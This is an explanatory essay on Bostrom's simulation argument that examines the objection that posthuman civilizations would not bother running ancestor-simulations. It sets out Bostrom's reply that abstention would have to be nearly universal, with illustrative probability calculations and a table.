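# The "they wouldn't bother" objection to the simulation argument, and Bostrom's reply

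## What does the simulation argument say, and where do posthuman wishes enter it?

The simulation argument is a piece of philosophical reasoning about what very advanced civilizations would do with their computers, and about what their choices imply for us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, started from the thought that such civilizations could run vast numbers of simulations containing people with minds like ours. He concluded that at least one of three propositions is true:

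1. Almost no civilizations at our level of development survive to technological maturity.
2. Almost no technologically mature civilizations are interested in running simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in computer simulations.

A common response is that such advanced beings wouldn't bother to simulate people like us because they would have better things to do. That may well be right, but it supports the second proposition, so it doesn't yet give us a reason to reject Bostrom's conclusion. The strength of the response depends on exactly what the second proposition requires, which in turn depends on the details of the argument.

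### The argument and the hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. It follows from the third proposition, given one further assumption about probability, but Bostrom asserts only that at least one of the three propositions is true. As Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, one can therefore accept the simulation argument and reject the simulation hypothesis, provided one believes one of the other two propositions.

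Bostrom has always been less confident in the simulation hypothesis than his reputation suggests. In the popular essay *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) called a degree of belief of something like 20% quite reasonable. In a reply to a critic, Bostrom (2009) wrote that we are probably not simulated. In the 2025 FAQ, he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and mostly declines to name a figure. He also remarks there that people who hear the argument often accept it immediately and say it is obvious which proposition is true, but they disagree about which one. He thinks many of them, perhaps all, are overconfident.

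Some published work still conflates the two ideas. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible ways to detect alien technology, says Bostrom concluded that simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones, which is the third proposition without its two alternatives. Thomas (2024) is more careful in *Simulation Expectation*, writing that Bostrom's argument is not, strictly speaking, an argument that we are simulated, although it suggests one. Thomas adds that most of the later discussion has been about the argument it suggests.

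### What counts as an ancestor-simulation

Bostrom uses "posthuman" to describe a civilization that has acquired most of the technology that physical law and the available matter and energy allow. His argument doesn't depend on when this happens, so it works equally well for someone who thinks it will take hundreds of thousands of years.

An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of the whole mental history of a people like us, with brains simulated in enough detail for the people to be conscious. It need not replay the simulators' own past, though the name suggests that it does. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, define it as a posthuman civilization's simulation of its own history "and of variations thereof", and the variations can be large. In one of Bostrom's examples, Napoleon did conquer Europe, and historians in that world built ours to find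 out what would have happened had he lost. Harris, who argues against the simulation hypothesis in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, agrees that repeating the details of history is beside the point. Similarly, Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, says that a simulated person need not copy any real human being, but only be a way that a human being might have been.

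The argument therefore depends on whether simulations contain minds with experiences like ours. Posthumans who had lost all curiosity about their past could still make the second proposition false by creating such minds for another purpose.

Bostrom does not count simulated creatures very unlike us, because he is less sure that we can reason about our own position by counting minds of very different kinds. Simulations of a single person count for very little, because an ancestor-simulation holds about 100 billion people and it would take about 100 billion one-person simulations to match it.

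### The formula

The core of the argument is a head count. Take all the civilizations that ever reach our level of technology, and define:

- f_P, the fraction of them that survive to become posthuman
- f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations
- N_I, the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs
- f_sim, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations

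Suppose that an ancestor-simulation contains, on average, as many people as an original civilization did before it became posthuman. Then for each original history there are f_P × f_I × N_I simulated histories of the same size, and

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents the original history. If the product f_P × f_I × N_I equals 1, half of all people live in simulations, and if it equals 99, 99% do. If one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, one in ten of those is interested, and each interested civilization runs a million simulations, the product is 10,000 and all but about one person in 10,000 is simulated.

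If N_I is astronomically large, f_sim can stay well below 1 only if f_P × f_I is small enough to offset it. The larger N_I is, the smaller that product must be. A product of two fractions can be tiny only if at least one of them is small. If the product is one in a trillion, for instance, at least one fraction must be one in a million or less. So either f_P is close to zero (the first proposition), f_I is close to zero (the second), or f_sim is close to one (the third).

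The supposition about equal populations hid a flaw in the original derivation. Bostrom and Kulczycki proposed two alternative repairs in 2011. One assumes that civilizations that never run many simulations do not have astronomically larger early populations than those that do.

Posthuman wishes enter the formula through f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilizations interested in running ancestor-simulations. Bostrom counts a civilization as interested if it contains at least some individuals who want to run them and have the resources to run a significant number. A few wealthy enthusiasts would be enough, even if the government and nearly all other citizens considered the practice a waste of time.

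A wish does not count if the civilization lacks the means to fulfill it. Nor does it count if the law reliably prevents its fulfillment, since Bostrom treats an effective ban as another way for the second proposition to be true. The word "significant" also matters, because a civilization that ran one ancestor-simulation and then lost interest would add almost nothing to the head count, and under the 2011 wording of the second proposition it would not qualify as interested.

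### Why the number of simulations is so large

The argument works only if N_I is enormous. Bostrom supports this by comparing the computing power an ancestor-simulation would need with the computing power a posthuman civilization could have.

He starts with the brain. Scaling up from a piece of nervous tissue that researchers have already replicated on computers, the part of the retina that enhances contrast, gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second for a whole human brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Sensory input adds almost nothing to this. Bostrom then multiplies by 100 billion humans, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds in a year, and arrives at roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (The factors he lists in fact multiply out to about ten times that, from 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷. He allows for errors of several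 orders of magnitude, so the slip does no harm.)

Bostrom compares this requirement with the capacity of a computer with the mass of a large planet. He uses Robert Bradbury's estimate that such a machine could perform about 10⁴² operations per second using only mechanisms already understood. By Bostrom's figures, it could run an ancestor-simulation with no more than about a millionth of its power for one second. Even with the higher, corrected estimate of the operations needed, it could simulate more than 60,000 complete human histories every second. A posthuman civilization might build many of these machines.

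Nobody has built anything like this, and the estimates are rough, but the margin is wide enough to allow for large errors. If simulating human history took a million times more computation than the corrected upper figure, one planet-sized computer working full time would still complete about two million such simulations a year.

How large N_I has to be is less settled than the original paper suggests. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found a mistake in the 2011 repair. With Bostrom and Kulczycki's example values, the corrected proof works only if a "significant number" of simulations means close to a trillion per civilization. A single planet-sized computer could run a trillion in about six months, so the hardware would be sufficient. But a civilization that ran only a billion ancestor-simulations would then count as uninterested, which makes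 the second proposition easier to satisfy than its wording implies.

The estimate of the computing power required covers brains but not the universe around them, which might seem to make it too low. Bostrom accepts that simulating a whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible, barring radically new physics, but he argues that the simulators need to supply only what the inhabitants observe. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. A simulated book needs a look, a weight and a texture, but the simulators need to fill in its atoms only when someone puts a page under a microscope.

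Computers inside the simulation are harder to reproduce, because their users can check the results of processes that nobody watches, so the simulators may have to model them continuously, down to individual logic elements. Bostrom thinks they could manage this, because we have little computing power by posthuman standards. If an inhabitant did notice something odd, the simulators could edit the person's memory or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. He therefore thinks that critics who calculate the resources needed to simulate a universe in full detail, as Vazza did in a 2025 paper on astrophysical constraints, do not address his argument.

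### Two assumptions

The head count includes simulated people only if they have experiences. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. He calls this assumption substrate-independence and concedes that it is somewhat controversial.

Godfrey-Smith (2023) is among those who doubt it, arguing that experience like ours may not be possible in a variety of non-biological forms. Chalmers thinks the pattern of activity matters more than the material, but he grants that the biological view is a serious possibility. If no computer program could be conscious, all three propositions might be false, because civilizations could survive and wish to create simulated people, but fail.

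The other assumption is that if a fraction x of all people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about which group you belong to, then your credence that you are in a simulation should be x. Bostrom compares this to a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. If 30% of the population carry it and you have not had your DNA tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, however different you are from everyone else in other ways. Thomas describes principles of this type as relatively uncontroversial, though the philosopher Brian Weatherson disagrees. Bostrom uses the principle to get from the third proposition, which is about what fraction of people are simulated, to the simulation hypothesis, which is that we are in a simulation. He doesn't need it to derive the three propositions.

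The dispute over posthuman interest usually leaves both assumptions unchallenged. Someone who says that advanced beings wouldn't bother has usually granted, at least for the sake of argument, that they could create conscious people if they wanted to.

### The consequence for our descendants

Bostrom ends the 2003 paper by arguing that unless we are living in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation. He considers the three propositions in turn. If almost no civilizations like ours become posthuman, ours probably won't either, since we have no evidence that we are special. If almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations, by the same reasoning our descendants probably won't, even if they become posthuman. And if almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, we almost certainly are too.

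In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom (2001) gave the name "transhumanist dogma" to the belief that humanity has a significant chance of reaching the posthuman stage and then running ancestor-simulations. He argued there, and again in the published abstract, that this belief is false unless we are already in a simulation, though the abstract does not use the label. Many people would like to believe both that humanity will reach technological maturity and that the world around them is not simulated. To believe both, they must accept that almost no posthuman civilization contains anyone with the wish, the means and the freedom to run ancestor-simulations in large numbers.

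## Why might posthumans not bother to simulate us?

Many people readily accept that almost no posthuman civilization would run ancestor-simulations. Some think posthumans would have nothing to learn from us, or no reason to care about us. Others think posthumans would have better ways to enjoy themselves, or would be appalled at the idea of creating people who suffer. Each of these reasons counts against only some of the possible motives for simulating us.

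### Nothing to learn

In *Why Reality Is Not a Video Game*, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2017) thinks advanced beings would already know enough about their evolutionary past and would be more interested in looking forward. He says they might keep virtual-reality museums where visitors could experience their ancestors' lives, but he calls simulating an entire universe "a colossal waste of time".

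Bostrom's argument doesn't require simulating an entire universe, because the simulators have to supply only what the inhabitants observe. Gleiser's museums are also a problem for his own objection. If the ancestors whom visitors meet there are conscious, they are simulated people of the kind Bostrom counts, although a small exhibit would add few of them.

His main point is that beings who know their past have no need to replay it. Zohreh Davoudi, a nuclear physicist who has proposed tests of the simulation hypothesis, had said something similar a year earlier at the American Museum of Natural History's *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. She said it would be useless to spend huge computing resources repeating what one has already done, but very interesting to change the parameters and see what happened. She meant the constants of physics, and many such changes would leave no people. But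 changing the conditions could be just as informative in history. Knowing what happened in 1914 doesn't tell anyone what would have happened if the Archduke's driver had taken a different turn, and ancestor-simulations include variations of this kind.

Posthumans might be able to answer such questions without running a simulation. Bostrom finds it "not too implausible" that ancestor-simulations would have negligible scientific value for beings so much more intelligent than us. This is a better version of the objection than Gleiser's, since it covers alternative histories as well as the real one. It's hard to know whether it is true. If small accidents have large effects on history, even a superb intellect might have to simulate events step by step to see how they turn out. Even if the objection is correct, it addresses only scientific motives.

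### No reason to care about us

At the American Museum of Natural History debate, the Harvard physicist Lisa Randall asked, "Why simulate us?" She said that there are so many other things to simulate, and that we are mostly interested in ourselves, so she didn't see why a higher species "would want to bother with us". Earlier that evening, she had called it audacious and ridiculous to think that simulators would come up with us.

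The cosmologist Max Tegmark replied that the simulators might not care about us at all. They might be simulating some physics, with us as a by-product. Randall granted that this was possible. David Chalmers had already made a similar joke, in which a child runs a million simulated universes overnight for a science experiment and exactly one of them produces conscious beings.

Tegmark's reply doesn't require simulators to be interested in people, but it does require far more computation. Bostrom's low estimate of the computation needed assumes that simulators concentrate on minds and fake most of the rest. Simulators who cared only about physics would have no reason to fake it, so they would have to compute a universe in detail. Davoudi pointed out that the laws of our universe may not permit that much computation, though a universe with different laws might. Bostrom agrees that the simulators'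 physics might allow much more powerful computers than ours, but he adds that with any given amount of computing power they could still run a vastly larger number of simplified simulations than complete ones.

A simpler answer to Randall is to accept her premise. If intelligent beings are mostly interested in themselves, they will probably be interested in where they came from. Bostrom's argument is mainly about civilizations that simulate people like their own ancestors, as humans might one day simulate people like us. These civilizations wouldn't have to find us remarkable, unlike the "higher species" of strangers Randall imagines, who would have to pick us out from everything else they might study.

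A great difference in intelligence doesn't rule out curiosity either. Biologists would love to watch the first living cells form, even though cells have no thoughts. Randall's question has more force against simulators who have no connection with anyone like us. Bostrom says it is unclear how we could estimate the chance that our simulators, if we have any, resemble us, except by speculating about their motives.

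### Better pleasures

Someone might simulate the past for fun, as people now play historical games. Neil deGrasse Tyson, who moderated the debate, said he could easily imagine our lives as some other entity's entertainment. Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that posthumans might not want such entertainment, because they might regard recreation as a much less efficient way of getting pleasure than stimulating the brain's reward centers directly. More generally, he suggested that many human desires might seem silly to anyone who became posthuman.

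This objection is strong if posthumans want only pleasure. But people who enjoy history usually want to know about the past, or to make something out of it, and wouldn't accept a pleasant sensation as a substitute. If pleasure took few resources to produce, a civilization would also have more left for everything else it valued.

Bostrom does not present the suggestion as likely. He says posthumans' motivations would have to differ greatly from those of their human predecessors, since many humans would certainly run ancestor-simulations if they had the means.

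### Moral revulsion

The philosopher David Pearce, who argues for abolishing suffering throughout the living world, makes a moral case in HedWeb's *Objections*. He thinks the idea of running an ancestor-simulation sounds plausible only because of how people describe it. He argues that running one would mean choosing to recreate Auschwitz, slavery, torture and witch-burning, with real victims. Because simulations would take few resources, the simulators might repeat these things countless times.

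Pearce expects posthumans to refuse to simulate us. In his view, understanding what others experience is part of intelligence, though IQ tests do not measure it. Beings who had overcome our intellectual limits would know what it is like to be burned alive, and he finds it inconceivable that they would then deliberately cause it. He admits that predictions of moral progress can sound naive, given the historical record, and describes his own reasoning as "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof".

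Bostrom considers an ethical prohibition in the 2003 paper, but he doubts that we, as we now see things, have clear grounds for calling it wrong to bring a human race into existence. We tend to think that the existence of our race has great ethical value. (He adds that moral agreement would not be enough without an effective ban.)

Pearce has two responses to this. The first is that simulations have an opportunity cost, because unless the simulators have infinite computing power, each simulation takes the place of another they could have run. If they want to create worthwhile lives, they should create as many of the best possible lives as they can, in paradises rather than in worlds like ours. The second is that our conviction that life is worth living comes less from disinterested reflection than from status quo bias, a tendency to favor whatever already exists, which he thinks we partly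 inherit. Nobody would choose to recreate their last toothache, and although we care for people with terrible diseases, we don't set out to create more people who have them.

Opportunity cost is a good argument against the idea that posthumans would simulate us out of benevolence. Parents have children knowing that the children will suffer, but they can't choose to have them in paradise, whereas posthumans perhaps could. The argument is much weaker against a simulator who is a historian or an artist, because a paradise wouldn't contain what they were looking for.

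The short time needed to simulate human history can be used to argue for either side. By the higher, corrected estimate, a planet-sized computer could run the whole of human history in about 15 microseconds, so a civilization devoted to paradises would hardly notice the lost computing time. But the computer could instead use that time to run about 100 billion blissful lives, assuming they take no more computation than ours. Someone who weighs the matter as Pearce does would consider giving up those lives an enormous sacrifice.

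The charge of status quo bias is less effective. Pearce may be right about why we value our existence, but whether posthumans would simulate us depends on what they value, and they might inherit the bias from us. He assumes that they will edit such biases out of themselves. The toothache comparison is also less convincing than it seems, because most people who would refuse to relive a toothache are still glad to have had the life that included it.

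Posthumans might also be able to study the past while avoiding the moral problem. Pearce suggests that they could simulate their ancestors' behavior without any accompanying experience, much as we simulate the weather. Historians would get their information and nobody would suffer. Such a simulation wouldn't count as an ancestor-simulation, because nobody in it would be conscious. If this is feasible, decent simulators would have a good reason not to create people like us. But Bostrom doubts that anything could behave exactly like a human being and lack conscious experience. If he is right, a simulation accurate enough to show what people would have done will also contain conscious people.

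Bostrom mentions the possibility, which he calls farfetched, that simulators could leave out the painful parts of people's lives and give them false memories of having lived through them. They could then run something very like our history without its suffering. He notes that you can take this idea seriously only when you aren't suffering.

### Reasons to simulate

In December 2001, Samantha, a member of a mailing list, asked why posthumans would run ancestor-simulations. Bostrom (2001) replied in *Re: New website* that it was not hard to think of motives. He listed curiosity, art, nostalgia, the wish to step into the past and play a historically significant person, the study of alternative histories, and a habitat for diseased people or for uploaded people, whose minds have moved from a brain to a computer.

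He added a motive he called "cool". A civilization might run simulations and reward the inhabitants for behaving well. Anyone who knew about this practice would be unsure whether they were in such a simulation, and so would have an extra reason to act morally.

Some motives on the list would produce more simulated people than others. Someone who wants to play Napoleon may need only a few conscious companions, and a habitat for uploaded people might look nothing like the early twenty-first century. The list also doesn't show how common any of these wishes would be. It is useful because the motives are so varied. A posthuman who already knew everything about history might still feel nostalgic, and one who could have any pleasure on demand might still want to make art.

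These motives are all optional, but Jeffrey White (2015) argues in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* that a civilization may need simulations to survive. A civilization like ours could destroy itself through the actions of states or individuals. White thinks it will probably have to keep developing large-scale, psychologically realistic simulations of societies to get past this danger, and that it will need them afterward to remain posthuman. He therefore wants to modify the second proposition. If he is right, most civilizations that never bother with simulations don't survive to become posthuman, so few posthuman civilizations would lack interest in them.

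White's argument is ingenious, but it assumes both that the simulations a civilization needs for its survival would contain conscious people and that the civilization would run a very large number of them. A government testing a peace treaty might need only a cruder model, or a few hundred runs.

Another proposed motive requires no human feelings. The essay *Our Reality* describes a hypothetical paperclip maximizer, an artificial superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might control the resources of thousands of galaxies and expect to meet rivals built by other civilizations. If superintelligences could work out one another's values before they met, they could avoid destructive conflicts and begin to trade. The maximizer might learn what its rivals are likely to value by simulating the kinds of civilization that produce them, especially in the period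 just before those civilizations build a superintelligence. A commenter on *are we so good to simulate* also expects simulations for science and trade, though with heavy uncertainty.

Most of the reasons for not simulating us would not deter a paperclip maximizer. It would have no interest in pleasure and no moral qualms, and it would study us only because doing so might help it make paperclips. But it would want to do this with as few resources as possible. Harris doubts that gathering intelligence requires complex simulations, because shorter histories or simulations without conscious beings might do just as well. Ancestor-simulations would have to be more useful to such a machine than anything else it could do with the same resources, including other ways of predicting its rivals, and nobody knows whether they would be.

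### Are posthuman motives beyond us?

One reply to this speculation is that we can't know what posthumans would want. Their purposes may be as far beyond us as ours are beyond a beetle. If so, it would be rash to say they wouldn't simulate us, since they might have reasons we lack the concepts to express.

Pearce uses this reply to support the objection. Running ancestor-simulations appeals to some humans of the early twenty-first century, but if we have no insight into what posthumans want, we have no grounds for thinking it would appeal to them. They would have an immense range of options, most of them inconceivable to us, so he concludes that the probability of their choosing this one might seem vanishingly small.

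Pearce is right that ignorance gives us no reason to expect ancestor-simulations, but it is no better a reason to expect their absence. He gets a tiny probability by treating ancestor-simulation as one option in a vast collection. Someone equally ignorant could say that posthumans either run ancestor-simulations or don't, and arrive at one half. The probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and ignorance gives us no basis for choosing one division over another. Bostrom's own indifference principle applies only to the question of which person you are within a known population. He says that it does not in general require treating rival hypotheses as equally likely just because we lack information.

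A posthuman civilization also wouldn't have to choose just one activity. It could run ancestor-simulations with a minute share of its resources while doing a great many other things. A vast range of options makes any particular one unlikely to be a civilization's main occupation, but it is much weaker evidence that no one there ever takes it up.

We may not be completely ignorant of posthuman motives. Some posthumans would be descended from creatures like us, and we are often curious about our ancestors, which is at least weak evidence that they would be curious about theirs. Pearce's prediction that posthumans will be compassionate also relies on some insight into their minds. It is fine to use such evidence, but anyone who does can no longer claim that posthuman motives are unfathomable, and has to weigh compassion against curiosity and other possible motives.

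### What the objection can establish

If one of these reasons for abstaining is correct and applies to almost all posthuman civilizations, then the second proposition is true and Bostrom's conclusion stands. To refute him, a critic would have to show that all three propositions are false, but arguing that posthumans wouldn't bother supports the second.

Critics often miss this. Gleiser says that Bostrom's argument works only if advanced intelligences are interested in simulating their ancestors, though he lists the three propositions himself. The third proposition requires that interest, but Bostrom doesn't assume it. When Tyson asked the panel at the American Museum of Natural History for the probability that we are in a simulation, Randall answered "effectively zero". She could give that answer and still accept Bostrom's argument. Harris describes the logic correctly. He argues for the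 second proposition, citing the danger of being shut down, and concludes that the simulation argument gives us little reason to believe the third.

The objection is still important because it can greatly reduce the probability that we are simulated. Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly one of the three propositions is true and you start by giving each a probability of one third. If an argument about posthuman motives persuades you to raise the probability of the second proposition to two thirds, and you divide the remainder equally between the other two, the probability of the third proposition falls to one sixth.

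How much the objection matters depends on a person's other beliefs. Someone who expects nearly all civilizations to destroy themselves can reject the simulation hypothesis without any view about what posthumans would want. Pearce can't, because he thinks humanity will soon spread beyond Earth and that extinction will then be effectively impossible. He also doubts that computers could be conscious, which is a separate challenge to Bostrom's argument. If he is wrong about that, his case against the simulation hypothesis depends on what posthumans will want.

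## How nearly universal would the lack of interest have to be?

Bostrom replies that the second proposition requires almost every posthuman civilization to abstain, so it is not enough for most posthumans to lack interest. If a few civilizations in a thousand run ancestor-simulations on the scale their computers allow, simulated people will still far outnumber everyone else. A civilization abstains only if nobody in it who has the means and the freedom to run large numbers of ancestor-simulations ever does so. Bostrom calls abstention by almost every civilization "convergence."

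### How the reply developed

Bostrom gave one of the earliest statements of the reply in a March 2001 mailing-list post, two months before the date he gives for the first version of his paper. The economist Robin Hanson had joked that the more we want our descendants to be rich, the more we should hope to be living in a simulation. Bostrom answered that the second proposition would be the best outcome, because simulators would probably often shut down a simulation once its inhabitants became posthuman and required a lot of resources to run. He added that this outcome "entails a strong convergence hypothesis", in which practically all posthuman civilizations lose a typical human motivation. He was discussing what we should hope for and what it would require, rather than answering an objection.

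In both the November 2001 revision and the 2003 version of his paper, Bostrom said that interested civilizations would have to be extremely rare. He wrote of a "fairly strong form of convergence" in 2001 and dropped the "fairly" in 2003.

Bostrom put it more informally in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that out of a million technologically mature civilizations, maybe "not even a single one" would create these simulations. Fridman suggested that they might abstain because the task was exceptionally difficult. Bostrom didn't think so, since a mature civilization wouldn't have to agonize over spending half its GDP on one simulation. If any small part of the civilization felt like creating simulations at any point in perhaps millions of years, there would be millions of them.

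### The threshold

According to the formula for f_sim, fewer than half of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations only if f_P × f_I × N_I is less than 1. Suppose that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman and that each interested civilization runs a million ancestor-simulations. Then f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested, must be below 1 in 100,000. If interested civilizations run a billion each, it must be below 1 in 100 million.

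The table gives f_sim for several values of f_I, with f_P fixed at 0.1. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested (f_I) | f_sim if each runs a million | f_sim if each runs a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 1 in a million | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 0.5 |
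| 1 in a billion | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

About 99% of people like us would still be simulated if 999 of every 1,000 posthuman civilizations abstained, even on the lower figure for N_I. The second proposition therefore needs a lack of interest more complete than what most people would call near-universal. Bostrom's "not even a single one" in a million is closer, although if each interested civilization ran a billion simulations, even one such civilization in a million would be far too many.

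A threshold of one half is also lenient. Someone who wants to be 99% confident of not being simulated needs f_I to be about a hundred times smaller still, roughly 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion.

The condition is easier to meet if few civilizations survive. In *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Bostrom imagined that only one civilization in a thousand reaches technological maturity. With a million simulations per interested civilization, the threshold for f_I would then be 1 in 1,000. Someone who doubts both that civilizations survive and that posthumans would be interested can therefore rely on a weaker form of each doubt.

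Chalmers points out another way the threshold could be relaxed. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his 2022 book on virtual worlds, he notes that posthumans might recreate human history physically, with living people on terraformed planets. These people would have experiences like ours without being simulated, and the formula leaves them out. If there were 1,000 such re-enactments for every original history, the product f_P × f_I × N_I could rise to about 1,000 before simulated people became the majority. Chalmers thinks considerations of physical resources reasonably support the assumption that simulated people would still greatly outnumber the rest, but he regards it as a substantive assumption that the argument depends on.

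### Civilizations and individuals

A few wealthy enthusiasts are enough to make a civilization count as interested, so the lack of interest would have to be far closer to universal among individuals than among civilizations.

Suppose that a posthuman civilization contains a billion individuals with enough computing power, and each decides independently. To keep the chance that at least one is interested below 1 in 100,000, each individual's chance of being interested must be below about 1 in 100 trillion. Ordinary variation in taste doesn't make an interest that rare. Almost no human preference is so rare that you would expect to search thousands of planets as populous as ours before finding one person who had it.

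The individuals wouldn't need especially large computing resources, either. By the higher, corrected estimate of the computation required, someone who controlled a billionth of one planet-sized computer could simulate the whole of human history in about four hours. They could complete a million such simulations in less than 500 years, which may not be a long time for a posthuman to spend on a hobby.

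Bostrom allows that a civilization could meet the condition through an effective ban as well as through a loss of desire. Moral disapproval would be enough without a law only if everyone shared it and acted on it. A view that nearly everyone shares still leaves a few people who don't share it or who act against it.

A law would also have to last. If a ban had a 99.9% chance of surviving each century, independently of earlier centuries, its chance of surviving for a million years would be about 0.005%. A ban could do better if it became harder to repeal over time, for instance because the civilization built enforcement into every computer. Nobody in that civilization could then ever use a large computer without supervision.

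Bostrom infers that if the second proposition is true, posthuman societies will be very different from human ones. They will not contain fairly wealthy, independent agents who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them. Strictly, a society whose members lacked only the desire to run ancestor-simulations would fit this description, and it might otherwise seem quite familiar. But it would be hard to remove just that one desire. People might want to run ancestor-simulations out of curiosity, nostalgia or artistic ambition, and a change that eliminated all of these motives would probably alter a great deal else.

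### Is convergence improbable?

These calculations show what has to be true if the second proposition is true, but they don't show that the proposition is improbable. That depends partly on why civilizations abstain, because their reasons determine whether abstention by "almost everyone, everywhere, always" would be a long series of coincidences.

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 posthuman civilizations, each has a 99% chance of abstaining, independently of the others. The chance that all of them abstain is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. On average, ten will run simulations. If each of those runs a million and f_P is 0.1, even one such civilization would be enough to make f_sim about 0.99. The second proposition is therefore almost certainly false if civilizations are like this.

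Now suppose there is a 30% chance that some common cause makes every posthuman civilization abstain, perhaps a fact they all discover or a change they all undergo. If there is no such cause, they behave as before. The chance that all 1,000 abstain is now slightly over 30%, about 7,000 times higher than before. It would still be about 30% with a million civilizations, whereas without a common cause it would be negligible.

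Any single civilization is almost equally likely to abstain in these two cases, with a 99% chance in the first and a 99.3% chance in the second. So a good argument that our own descendants would probably not bother is very weak evidence for the second proposition. We also need to know whether the same reason would apply to every other civilization.

The common cause makes a large difference to the probability that we are simulated. Chalmers argues in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that your confidence that you are simulated should equal the expected fraction of people like you who are simulated. In the first case that is about 99.9%. In the second it is about 70%, because there is a 30% chance that the fraction is zero. The objection therefore lowers the probability, but it does not make the simulation hypothesis unlikely. For that, the common cause would have to be more likely than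 not.

Bostrom made a similar distinction about extinction on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the risk most likely to kill us may differ from the one most likely to have killed almost all civilizations, if something did, because that risk would have to be fairly uniform across them. He then qualified this by saying that different civilizations could succumb to different risks.

Nearly all civilizations would have to end up with the same practice, but they needn't have the same reason for it. Suppose that moral revulsion, boredom and legal prohibition would each independently stop 99% of posthuman civilizations. Only one in a million would be stopped by none of them, and with a million simulations per interested civilization, f_sim would be about 0.09. Together, the three reasons support the second proposition better than any one of them could alone. The weak point is the assumption that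 they are independent. A civilization that tolerates cruelty may also dislike regulation, and if the exceptions to one reason tend to be exceptions to the others, many more than one in a million will be stopped by none of them.

Bostrom's remarks in the same interview suggest what a common cause might look like. Fridman said that the first two propositions felt unlikely to him, so he naturally leaned toward the third, and he asked whether this was a mistake. "Not necessarily," Bostrom replied, but he said there is much we don't understand about the motivations of mature civilizations. He suggested that nearly all of them would create machine superintelligence before they could run large numbers of ancestor-simulations, and that this might radically change their goals. They would also gain direct control over their own mental states, and might then drop many of the things we now do to get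 pleasant experiences.

Bostrom also suggested that we may be too limited to notice very strong reasons for or against certain actions. People today do different things partly because they don't know what is best. If a superintelligence advised them, they might all see that one course was obviously right.

This is a serious possibility, and Bostrom raises it himself even though he insists that the condition is strict. It works best for reasons that would apply to an agent whatever its goals, such as a hidden danger. Civilizations that want quite different things could all learn that running ancestor-simulations was a bad way to get any of them. It works less well for ultimate goals, because two beings can agree on all the facts and still want different things. A being that wanted ancestor-simulations for their own sake wouldn't stop wanting them just because it had become better informed.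 Bostrom offers no particular reason that would lead nearly all civilizations not to run simulations, and superintelligent advisers might instead discover an overwhelming reason to run them.

### One civilization, or one authority

Convergence sounds like a strong requirement partly because we imagine a great many civilizations. Chalmers discusses a case with only one. He calls anything that would prevent simulated people like us from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones a "sim blocker", and one of his examples is "We are alone". In this scenario, we are the only unsimulated humanlike beings in the galaxy, and we happen never to create simulated ones. Only one population has to die out or abstain, which he finds more plausible a priori than many populations doing so.

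He is right about the arithmetic. If there is only one posthuman civilization, and it has a 99% chance of abstaining, then there is a 99% chance that all posthuman civilizations abstain. But that figure has to cover everyone who ever lives in the civilization, so the problem of the lone enthusiast remains. It also has to be the only posthuman civilization anywhere, not just in its own galaxy, because Bostrom's fractions cover all civilizations.

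Bostrom thinks some civilizations probably do run ancestor-simulations. He told Fridman that the universe looks very big, and that according to the most popular current theories it is infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many civilizations and every possible outcome happens somewhere. If so, some civilizations certainly run ancestor-simulations, and the objection depends on how rare they are. A shared cause for the lack of interest could allow exceptions, but it would have to affect all but a minute proportion of civilizations.

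A single authority could have much the same effect as a single civilization. If one government or artificial superintelligence controlled all the large computers in a civilization and had a 50% chance of permanently forbidding ancestor-simulations, the chance that everyone there abstained would be at least 50%, even if billions of citizens wanted to run them. If it ruled 1,000 civilizations, there would be at least a 50% chance that all of them abstained. Concentrated power makes universal abstention much easier to achieve, but it does not make the authority more likely to forbid simulations than to allow them. An authority that chose to run simulations could also devote far more computing power to them than any hobbyist could.

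### How confident are the participants?

The number of civilizations and the chance of a common cause are both unknown, so it isn't surprising that people who accept the same argument come to different conclusions.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom explained how extreme the convergence would have to be, but he also thought it sensible, given our ignorance, to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three propositions. That gives the second proposition a probability of about one third, so he evidently didn't regard his reply as a refutation of it. In *The Simulation Argument*, a popular article from the same year, he wrote that each of the three propositions may seem implausible at first sight, yet at least one of them is true. We therefore can't reject convergence just because it is hard to believe, since the alternatives are hard to believe too.

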